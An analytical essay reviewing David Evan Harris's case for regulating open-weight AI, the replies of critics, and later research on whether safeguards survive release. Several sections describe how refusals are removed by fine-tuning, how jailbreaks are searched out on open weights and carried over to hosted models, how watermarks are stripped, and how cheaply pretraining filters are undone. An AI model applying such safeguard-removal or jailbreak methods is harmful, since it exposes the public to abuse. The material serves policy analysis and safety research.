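# David Evan Harris's argument that open-source AI is uniquely dangerous

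## The essay and its argument

"Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous" is an essay by David Evan Harris, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, who had earlier worked at Meta. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published it in January 2024. The essay is about AI models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Harris argues that nobody can monitor, limit or recall these models after their release, which makes them suited to people who want to deceive, defraud or abuse others at scale. He argues that governments should therefore regulate them.

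*Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024) told a US Senate subcommittee about Harris's work at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, on the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams, which included fighting online election interference and protecting public figures. *David Evan Harris*, a contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, says Harris was a research manager on the Responsible AI team. Harris then taught AI ethics and civic technology at Berkeley's Haas School of Business. Harris's later writing repeatedly draws on a lesson from Facebook, which cut back viral videos in 2018 and lost the audience to TikTok. Harris told the senators that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one takes its place. If that is right, restraint by most AI developers achieves little as long as one developer publishes a powerful model.

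### From a leak to an essay

A leak prompted Harris's first article. In early 2023 Meta gave 4,000 outside researchers access to LLaMA, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own). Within days someone had posted it on the message board 4chan. A New York Times account that Harris attached to the testimony describes the debate inside Meta before the release. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that opening the technology would attract countless researchers to improve it. The legal and policy teams feared that it would also reach people with bad intentions, and that Meta would be blamed.

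In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak, complaining that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The same month Harris wrote about the leak in the Guardian, saying he was "terrified by what could happen next" (*What happens when open source AI falls into the wrong hands?*, 2023). According to CITRIS, a University of California technology institute with which Harris was affiliated, Harris's main worry in the article was political. People could run the model without any safety systems and use it to make false content more convincing or to script deepfakes (fabricated recordings) of political candidates.

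In *Open-Source LLMs*, Schneier and Waldo (2023) welcomed the same events as "an era of LLM democratization", though they granted that people would use some of the models for disinformation or abuse.

Later that year Meta deliberately released a successor, Llama 2, for download. Harris's Guardian article had been about a breach, but by the time he published the long version of his argument in Tech Policy Press on 4 December 2023, he was objecting to a company's policy. The long version, *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023), was also an early submission to a public consultation that President Biden's executive order on AI had set in motion. NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, ran the consultation and took comments until 27 March 2024. The IEEE Spectrum essay, published a month after the Tech Policy Press article, makes the same case more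 briefly. The numbered reasons, the fullest set of examples and the comparison with nuclear weapons come from the long version.

### What a release hands over

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each part of the model's artificial neural network acts on the next, and training adjusts them until the output is good. Producing the weights of a leading model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying them costs about as much as copying any other big file.

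ChatGPT is a hosted, or closed, model. A user's question goes to OpenAI's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. OpenAI can therefore read the exchange, refuse the request, limit the number of requests, close the account, or replace the model overnight. A downloaded model runs entirely on the user's machine, with no account for the developer to close. If the developer later finds a fault and publishes a safer version, the old file still works.

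Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning. This means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at legal drafting. Developers use much the same technique to make models refuse harmful requests, often adding filters around the model as a second safeguard. Because the refusals come from training, further training can remove them.

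The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, calls a model "open-weight" if the public can download its weights. The term is narrower than "open source", which in ordinary software means public code under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. A model can be open-weight while its training data stays secret.

### Why "unsecured"

Harris objected to calling such models "open source" for two reasons. The term refers partly to legal licences, which spy agencies and fraud rings do not care about, and it has no settled meaning for AI, where openness comes in degrees. The executive order used the phrase "Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights", which Harris thought accurate but unusable because the best available acronym was DUM-WAM. Harris chose "unsecured" to convey both that the developer decided not to secure the weights and that the result threatens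 security.

A critic can fairly object to the second half of that definition, because whether these models threaten security is the question in dispute, and calling them "unsecured" presupposes that they do. "Unsecured" also suggests negligence, although Meta published Llama 2 deliberately and for stated reasons. Calling ChatGPT "secured" makes it sound safe, although Harris accepts that users can "jailbreak" hosted models, or trick them into bypassing their safeguards. "Democratization", the term favoured by supporters of open release, is no more neutral, and Harris puts it in quotation marks.

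The essay's description of openness as a spectrum is also in some tension with its division of all models into two categories. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern open-weight models, rejects the two-category framing in its title but agrees that a released model cannot be recalled. Two categories do fit that point, because outsiders either have the weights or they don't. The term "open-weight" makes the same distinction without the accusation in Harris's term "unsecured".

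### The argument, step by step

Harris does not set the argument out formally. It comes to roughly this:

1. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit how much each user produces, patch its faults and withdraw it.
2. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this to copies on other people's hardware.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and can train the model to be better at a harmful task.
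4. Most sophisticated threat actors could not train a comparable model themselves. (This is Harris's term for organised misusers with staff, hardware and some technical talent: militaries, intelligence agencies, criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations.)
5. Society's other defences are not ready. Social networks, messaging apps and other distribution channels cannot yet detect AI-generated content accurately at scale.
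6. So each release of a powerful model imposes an irreversible risk on society.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from where the model runs, and hardly anyone disputes them. The *International AI Safety Report* states that there is no way to roll back all copies of a published model or get safety updates to all of them. Premise 1 is about what a host can do, though a careless host may do none of it.

An episode from August 2024 illustrates premise 2. Harris and Dave Willner, a fellow at Stanford, had asked Hugging Face and Civitai, two websites that distribute models, why they offered Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people were using to make child sexual abuse material. In an article that Harris attached to the Senate testimony, they report that the model then disappeared from Hugging Face, where users had downloaded it more than six million times in the previous month. Hugging Face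 denied having taken it down. The model stayed on Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Its disappearance from Hugging Face did not affect the millions of copies that users had already downloaded.

Official opinion on premise 3 is close to Harris's. NTIA's *Public Safety* concludes that common safety measures "do not reliably work" on models with widely available weights. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still found no method that gives reliable assurance, though newer techniques make some kinds of tampering harder.

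Premises 4 and 5 are claims about current conditions, which could change. Withholding weights would protect less if criminal groups could afford to train models themselves, and releasing weights would be less dangerous if detection improved. Harris seems aware of this and writes that society is "not yet" able to contain the risk.

Harris's premises establish that a release is irreversible and that some of the people who download the model will be hostile, but not how much harm will follow. That depends on what those people could already do. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a broad consensus that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk an open-weight model adds beyond closed models and other existing technology. Harris compares open-weight models with hosted ones throughout, but seldom with search engines or with the open-weight models already in circulation. The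 comparison with existing open-weight models matters because nobody can recall Llama 2, so every threat actor who wants it has it, and a new release adds only whatever the new model does better. The argument is therefore strongest against releasing models more capable than any already available to download, which fits Harris's objection to "further release of cutting-edge unsecured AI".

### Nine reasons

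Harris lists nine reasons why bad actors would nearly always prefer an open-weight model. Three of them concern the developer's loss of control after release. A developer that hosts its model can spot misuse and disable abusive accounts, but it does not know who is using a downloaded copy and so cannot check that copy for biased results either. Hosting also lets the developer cap each user's output, whereas someone running the model at home is limited only by hardware and can produce large amounts of personalised, interactive propaganda, including astroturfing, where a few operators pose as a grassroots movement. Finally, the developer can patch a hosted model. Harris imagines a developer learning that a modified Llama 2 can design biological weapons and having no way to get it back.

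Four more concern adapting the model for abuse. Researchers had already shown that fairly simple changes could remove safeguards, and a developer will not notice when this happens on someone else's machine. Fine-tuning can also make a model better at synthetic biology, misinformation or persuasion. A model can sort through masses of public or stolen personal data to pick out likely scam victims or targets for an influence campaign. Lastly, it may help design dangerous materials. Harris supports this point by citing testers who found significant risks in GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release.

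Those two models are closed. The tests showed what a leading model could do without its final safeguards, but applying the results to open-weight models requires assuming that they would reach the same level. That was a forecast in December 2023. It looks better supported now, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by six to twelve months.

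Harris's remaining two reasons concern damage to other people's defences. Researchers had used open-weight models to develop jailbreaks that sometimes also worked on hosted models. Someone with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt shifts the model's response, search for a wording that defeats the safeguards, and then try it on other models. NTIA accepts the point and notes that the same experiments often help researchers build defences. Harris's other reason is that an open-weight model can automatically remove watermarks, the hidden signals that mark content as AI-made, by rewording a text or reprocessing an image.

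Some of Harris's nine reasons overlap. The one about profiling mostly repeats the point about missing rate limits, and the one about dangerous materials mostly repeats the point about removable safeguards. Watermark removal is the weakest reason, at least for text, because a hosted chatbot will also reword a paragraph for anyone who asks. The jailbreak reason deserves more prominence than seventh place. If attacks carry over from open-weight models to hosted ones, then a release also weakens the hosted systems that Harris presents as the safer alternative.

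### What the examples show

Meta published Llama 2 with a 27-page "Responsible Use Guide". Other people soon made Llama 2 Uncensored, a version without the safety features, and offered it free on Hugging Face. One of Harris's undergraduates installed it in 15 minutes on a MacBook Pro with an older processor. When asked how to build a bomb from household materials, and how to kill the most people with $100,000, the model gave answers that Harris calls "compelling, if not fully coherent".

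This is good evidence that removing safeguards was easy and that using the result took no special skill or equipment, but it is poor evidence of danger. The bomb-making instructions were "not fully coherent," which is a real limitation. Harris also does not report that anyone with relevant knowledge checked whether the answers were correct, or whether someone could have found better ones in an afternoon with a search engine.

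GPT-4chan shows how one person could turn a general model into a specialised abusive one. (The name combines "GPT" and "4chan" and is unrelated to GPT-4.) Its creator took a model from EleutherAI, a non-profit that set out to make a freely available equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3, and trained it to write hate speech in the style of 4chan. Hugging Face eventually removed it, but it had already been downloaded more than 1,500 times and remained available elsewhere, so the removal came too late to matter much. Harris goes on to describe mass campaigns of automated hatred, which the model could be used for, but he does not cite a case of one.

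Harris also cites an audio deepfake, circulated shortly before Slovakia's close 2023 election, in which the losing candidate seemed to discuss buying votes. He writes that it "may have" influenced the outcome but does not identify the software behind it, so the case provides no evidence about open-weight models in particular. It does support premise 5, since a fake recording got through to voters.

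Perhaps the best example is one that Harris covers in only a couple of sentences. Individuals were using open-weight models to make child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. This harm had already happened, and causing it took little technical skill.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

An obvious objection to premise 4 is that the most dangerous actors, wealthy states, can train their own models whatever Meta does. Harris concedes this for a very small number of intelligence agencies and militaries, but he estimates that there are hundreds or even thousands of sophisticated threat actors, and most of them cannot train their own models. His reply follows the logic of nuclear non-proliferation. Some states will keep their weapons, but it is still worth trying to keep the number of owners small.

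Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, mocks the comparison as the talk of an elite that thinks AI is too dangerous for "mere peasants". That is unfair to Harris, who uses the comparison only to argue that an incomplete barrier can still be worth having, and it supports that point.

The nuclear comparison works less well as a guide to policy. Inspectors can count warheads and track uranium because these are physical and scarce, and a file of weights is neither. Publishing a model is worse than ordinary proliferation in one respect, because it equips every threat actor at once, whereas selling a bomb to one government leaves the others no closer to having one. A model already published can also no longer be kept in "few hands". The larger difference is that open-weight models have many good uses, as Harris says, and most of the dispute is about how to weigh those benefits,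 which nobody needs to do for handing out warheads.

### Harris's qualifications, and the word "uniquely"

Harris does not write as an opponent of open source. Harris's students have added about 439,000 words to Wikipedia, and the Global Lives Project, which Harris founded, has given the Internet Archive close to 500 hours of video under open licences. In the long version of the essay, Harris grants that the open-source movement has an important role in AI, that no single entity should be the gatekeeper, and that not every open-weight model is a threat. Harris favours thresholds that would apply stricter rules only to more capable models, and would allow a release if the developer can show that nobody can repurpose the model for harm.

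The practical effect of that last concession depends on the standard of proof. Elsewhere in the article, Harris suggests that removing the safety features should not be significantly cheaper or easier than training a similar model from scratch. That standard is very hard for a powerful model to meet. If a developer spent $50 million on training, removing the safeguards would have to cost an attacker close to $50 million. The exception is coherent, but no powerful model could have qualified for it in late 2023.

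The essay's title calls open-source AI "uniquely" dangerous. If that means open-weight models cause harms that closed ones cannot, Harris's own evidence counts against it, since the testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models. In the long version, Harris asks only why unsecured AI is "more dangerous", which is easier to defend but brings back the question of marginal risk. "Uniquely" fits best as a description of the loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word similarly when it refers to "unique forms of unmonitorable misuse". Even so, the loss of control comes from strangers having the weights, however they got them. LLaMA was a restricted model when it leaked, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights today would put its developer in the same position.

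Harris also reports setting out to find rules specifically for open-weight models and ending up with almost none. Nearly all of the rules in the article "make sense to apply to secured AI systems as well". This is compatible with calling open-weight models uniquely dangerous, because the same rule can be easy for one developer to follow and close to impossible for another. For example, Harris wants every AI system to watermark its output robustly or shut down. OpenAI can add the watermark on its own servers, where users cannot disable it. In some open-weight image generators, a user could turn it off by deleting a single line of code, and Harris knew of no open-weight developer that had released a watermark that was hard to disable.

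## Why open-source advocates reject the argument, and the positions in between

Open-source advocates have mostly argued against Harris's position, which many other people share, without addressing his essay, and no major reply names him. The most careful case against the position appeared in February 2024, a month after the IEEE Spectrum version of the essay. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) accept nearly everything Harris says about what a developer loses by publishing weights, but deny that this loss shows how dangerous a release is.

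The paper has 25 authors, mostly academics. A few had an interest in the outcome because they worked for organisations that publish or distribute open-weight models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. However, one of the paper's firmest conclusions goes against open models.

### What they concede

"Foundation model" is a common name for a large general-purpose model, and Kapoor and colleagues call one "open" if its weights are widely available, so they are discussing the same models as Harris. They list five ways in which open models differ from closed ones:

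- More people can get them. A licence may exclude some users, but developers struggle to enforce it, as the LLaMA leak showed. Cost and lack of expertise still keep some people out.
- Users can customise them much more freely, which includes training away the safeguards. Closed services that offer fine-tuning have a similar problem.
- Users can run them locally, so a hospital or bank need not send its data to anyone.
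- The developer cannot take them back.
- The developer cannot monitor or moderate their use. There is a partial exception when users rent the model from a specialised hosting company, because the developer can ask that company to watch for abuse.

The last two are Harris's second premise, and in their point about customising, Kapoor and colleagues concede most of his third. But they also trace benefits to the same properties. Companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Researchers can keep using an open model because nobody can recall it. Some research also needs a model without safeguards, such as simulations of online behaviour that include toxic speech. Researchers also used open weights to study how safeguards can be removed and how attacks carry over from open models to closed ones, and Harris relies on findings of this kind.

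### Marginal risk, with phishing as the example

The disagreement is over whether irreversibility makes open-source AI dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues say that anyone arguing that it does should assess the marginal risk of each kind of misuse separately. They divide this assessment into six parts, using a method borrowed from computer security.

One of their test cases is a 2023 paper by Hazell on spear phishing, which is email fraud tailored to the victim. The six parts apply to it as follows:

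1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is a fraudster with little skill who plans the campaign and leaves the writing to a model. Hazell is clear about this.
2. Establish how much harm there is without open models. Tailored email scams are older than language models. Hazell describes some successful ones but does not estimate their overall cost to society, so there is no baseline from which to measure an increase.
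3. Establish what already protects people. Email services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. Hazell says little about how well the filters work.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add. Cheaper writing matters only if the extra emails get past the filters and fool someone, and Hazell does not examine whether they would. A full answer would also need a comparison with hosted chatbots, which may well write the same email, since a request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice looks innocent.
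5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. They can use language models too, and Hazell discusses one that Google built for security work, but not how robust such defences would be.
6. State the assumptions. The alarming conclusion requires that filters will fail and that writing used to be a costly part of the fraud. If fraudsters could already get convincing text for next to nothing, a free writer saves them little.

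AI-written phishing may still be harmful. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that the study does not, by itself, show that open models make phishing worse. They reached the same conclusion about six of the seven misuse studies they examined, all except the one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

They also analysed two risks themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security holes, because attackers already had such tools and defenders had better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, and thought good defences would be hard to find. They made the first judgement in early 2024, on the assumption that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.

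Harris's article identifies the attackers well and covers defences at length, since much of it concerns social networks, messaging apps and the companies that sell custom DNA. But it has very little on existing harm, or on what open models add to it. For example, Harris claims that someone running a model at home can produce unlimited propaganda. Kapoor and colleagues point out that running fake accounts and avoiding moderators probably costs a propagandist far more than writing the posts. If so, removing the limit on writing changes less than Harris suggests.

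They also give a figure that bears on Harris's fourth premise, that most organised misusers could not train a comparable model. Training the whole Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, which would cost about $6 million at the February 2024 cloud price of $1.80 an hour. Staff and failed attempts would add to the cost, but a large criminal syndicate, or almost any state, could afford that much. The premise is more plausible for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

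The framework has weaknesses as a guide to what to release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. A developer who waits for evidence of marginal risk before withholding a model will also get some of that evidence from the release itself, when it is too late to act on it. And if people compare each new model only with the last one they could download, they may judge each increase in risk to be small and miss how large the total has become.

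A more recent version of the argument has this last problem. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security holes, to a small group of organisations. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, reports that within weeks two security firms got comparable results with older open-weight models. R Street takes this as proof that restricting one model does not contain a capability. That seems right, and it weakens the case for withholding the next model. But the capability was available to everyone partly because developers had already published the weights of those older models, which is what Harris wanted them to stop doing.

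### Who gets to decide

Many advocates care more about power than about measuring misuse. Lambert and Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly (though this leaves out Google) and open-weight models as the only counterweight for startups, universities and businesses. Their best example is that Anthropic reduced its most advanced model's capability when customers used it to improve other people's models, which customers don't have to worry about with a model they have downloaded.

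AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly argues against holding open models back while their risks are uncertain, because that would leave businesses dependent on a handful of firms for paywalled services. The programmer antirez, replying to Anthropic's chief executive in July 2026, accepts that AI could cause human extinction but sees the danger in a few CEOs making choices for humanity without a mandate. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may say, and that when thousands of products depend on the same model, they can all fail in the same way.

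Harris briefly offered two answers to this. The first is public AI infrastructure, in which governments would pay for computing power so that people without commercial investors could build powerful models, though these would still be closed. The second is competition policy, including limits on vertical integration where a company uses it to shut rivals out of chips, cloud services or models.

These answers deal with who can build a model. They help less with the concerns of people who want to run one privately or set their own rules for it, because a public body that hosts a model can monitor its users and change the terms of use.

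Still, open weights spread power less than their advocates claim. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, disputes that they break up oligopolies at all, and argues for holding open and closed models to the same standards, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they will make the chip market less concentrated. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) adds that most people cannot afford the hardware to run a large model, so they rent it from a commercial host. Its remedy, public provision, is close to Harris's, except that the models would be open.

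Harris also replies to the complaint that regulation stifles innovation. He compares AI rules to California's 1979 organic certification law, which made life harder for the state's farmers at first but left them ahead of everyone else when national standards arrived in 1990. Strict AI rules, he argues, would likewise favour careful companies and the places that adopt the rules first. But careful developers of open models might not benefit. Kapoor and colleagues warn that these developers would find it difficult or impossible to comply with a rule that made them responsible for what users do later. Organic farmers can comply at some cost, but if an open developer can comply only by closing its model, the rule strengthens the companies that Lambert and Xu complain about.

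### Inspection and defence

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, is the industry's main statement in favour of open weights. Companies and other organisations signed it while US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", so they accept Harris's second premise.

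Open-source advocates argue that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards, while a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside can detect. Lambert and Xu quote the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

The saying fits ordinary software better than AI. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and publish a correction, which users then install. A file of weights has no lines of code to read, although researchers can run experiments on it that they couldn't run on a closed model. A fraudster who finds a fault useful can also keep using the old version. Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious than the letter, writing that weights make some kinds of scrutiny possible, but that questions such as where a model's biases come from also require the training data, which developers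 of open models often don't release.

The other argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks. This is plausible for computer security, where a company can search its own code for flaws before a criminal does. The letter extends the argument to safety in general, which is much harder to defend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with the example of biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to get. Developing and distributing a defence takes years even if everything goes well, and more copies of the model would not speed up vaccine manufacturing.

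### The companies behind the letter

Most of the signatories stood to gain from open models. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Lü (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, discusses their motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and had announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on developing open-weight models. Meta gives models away and so undercuts rivals that charge for theirs. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups that could not afford to train a large model. Microsoft signed even though Lü describes it as OpenAI's largest shareholder. Lü explains this as hedging, because Microsoft also rents out the computers on which open models run.

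Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the three companies' open letter on its first day. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had signed by the next day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, with Anthropic still absent.

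In 2023 Harris praised OpenAI and Anthropic for deciding that open models did not fit their principles, though he granted that a cynic might put the decision down to profit. Now that OpenAI has signed the letter, he can no longer cite the company as an opponent of open weights in general. The signature does not show that OpenAI thinks its best models are safe to publish, and signing a letter commits a company to much less than publishing a model does. Harris also oversimplified the earlier history. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders decided in 2019 that it was too dangerous to go on releasing GPT weights, but that year OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, up to the largest version. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the release.

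### Positions in between

Almost everyone in this debate, including Harris, would allow some open-weight models. They disagree about which models are too dangerous to publish and who bears the burden of proof.

Seger and colleagues gave an early answer in 2023, in one of the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined. They thought that open release had so far done much more good than harm, but that the risks might outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models likely to arrive soon. They worried mainly about capabilities that could cause serious physical harm or disrupt society. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the study's section on cyberattacks identified no particular attackers and gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident. This criticism is fair for claims about 2023 but less so for forecasts.

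Harris, like Seger and colleagues, would restrict only the more capable models, but they set the threshold differently. One of the tests Harris suggested for a higher-risk model was a training cost above $100,000, and Llama 2 cost about sixty times that. Seger and colleagues had in mind models that did not exist yet. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that AI safety institutes, outside experts and international oversight bodies define such thresholds.

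Anthropic wants a model's release to depend on test results. In the July 2026 statement that contains the biology example, Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with Harris about safeguards and recall. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. He says the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective.

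Amodei thought this was close to a consensus. In August, however, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported that the US government's voluntary review apparently excluded open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia.

Anthropic's proposal formally treats all developers alike, but its practical effect depends heavily on what happens to open models that fail the test. A closed model that could help make a weapon might still pass with filters and monitoring, but an open one would have to pass without them. Amodei hopes that new training methods will help, but until they do, a strict test would amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Harris's argument leads to much the same result. The main difference is that Anthropic asks for evidence about each model first. Anthropic also sells closed models, so it would gain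 from a strict test.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), noticed the same gap. Alexander doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run but would not restrict them yet, partly for political reasons. Governments resist paying to prevent a disaster and then overreact after the first one, so campaigners who demand restrictions now would use up their influence and lose. Alexander would rather make an honest prediction and wait for a "foreshock", a first serious but survivable harm. Waiting would also give people time to see the benefits of open weights, which Alexander takes seriously. In Alexander's view, people who own their AI would be "free yeomen" rather than serfs who rent it on a company's terms.

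Alexander expects the warning to come in time. The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives defenders some notice. Criminal hackers would cause billions of dollars of damage before they could bring down the internet. Bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent, and AI should make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one.

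A ban after that attack would stop the next model but leave every copy of the current one in circulation. Alexander's plan can still work if the current model only doubles the danger. It fails if capabilities grow so fast that nobody attempts an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Alexander calls this the strongest counterargument. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments.

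## The evidence on the points in dispute

Alexander proposes waiting for a warning, while Harris proposes restricting releases before one comes. The choice between them depends partly on things that researchers can measure. Most of the measurements date from 2025 and 2026, so neither Harris nor Kapoor and colleagues had them when they wrote.

### Can safeguards survive release?

The usual safeguards on open-weight models mostly don't survive deliberate attempts to remove them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of open-weight language models that people had altered to weaken their safeguards, and tested 20 of the altered models on prompts about topics such as election disinformation and crime. Unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the unsafe prompts on average, and the altered ones complied with far more. However, according to West Point's Combating Terrorism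 Center, removing refusals from the largest models is an uncertain process and often makes them worse at other things.

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it, so researchers have tried to keep that knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. They then tested all the models on harmless biology exam questions, as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the others on these questions and about as well on everything else tested.

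The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could answer the questions if someone put the relevant text in its prompt, and no defence they tried withstood this combined with further training. They point out that anyone who can find the text can also read it, so the model may not add much in that case.

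Ten thousand steps may not cost an attacker much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 of computing. Their experiments removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The filtering selectively weakened the models on viruses, especially the larger models. But about $80 of computing restored the lost performance in even the largest model. An attacker would also need suitable data and some skill, which not everyone has.

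Harris suggested that removing a model's safety features should not be much cheaper than training a similar model from scratch. Filtering falls far short of that standard, because 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used in the original training.

Better methods may make such attacks more expensive. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also suppressed the unwanted subject, in this case medicine, during training. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The model was small, and the trade-off between resistance and general quality improved with size. Still, 20 times $100 is only $2,000, which might deter a bored teenager but not the criminal syndicates that Harris worries about.

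Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried filtering on one of the most capable open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks, an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

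Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the effects of filtering last longest when developers remove a whole field of science, and leaves open whether filtering can work for harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computers is to defending them. Moonshot wanted a model that excelled at programming, and a good programmer knows much of what a hacker needs to know.

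The safeguards on closed models fail too. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of harmful requests in every system the institute had tested. But some systems took much more effort to jailbreak than others. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the older one and more than 7 hours from the newer. Companies defend against biological misuse more heavily than most other kinds, and some closed models took about as little time to jailbreak as open ones.

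According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. However, another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

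Harris was right about the safeguards on open-weight models but overrated those on closed ones. A company that hosts its model can protect it fairly well if it makes the effort. Nobody has yet shown how to build safeguards into a released model that a determined attacker can't remove without spending more than a trivial sum.

### Disinformation, fraud and abuse imagery

Harris expected propagandists to prefer models that they could run themselves, and at least one state-backed group, the Russian fake news network CopyCop, appears to. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future counts more than 300 new CopyCop sites in 2025 and judges that a US citizen in Moscow very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence. The company identified two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 that CopyCop was probably running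 on its own servers to generate articles, instead of using Western AI services.

The models do not seem to have made the network much more effective. Recorded Future found only marginal improvements in the network's methods. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished other people's news. The network instead attracted readers with content such as deepfakes and fake interviews with whistleblowers, which sympathetic influencers then spread. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' point that writing is a small part of a propagandist's costs. It may also matter that the Llama models were small, with 8 billion parameters.

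Better writing could make propaganda more convincing. In AISI's experiments, people discussed politics with a range of language models, and small open models trained to persuade could be as persuasive as much larger and more expensive ones. This supports one of Harris's nine reasons, that fine-tuning can make a model more persuasive. But the same techniques tended to make the models less accurate, and AISI's early research found no sign that more persuasive models had yet led more people to believe misinformation in real life.

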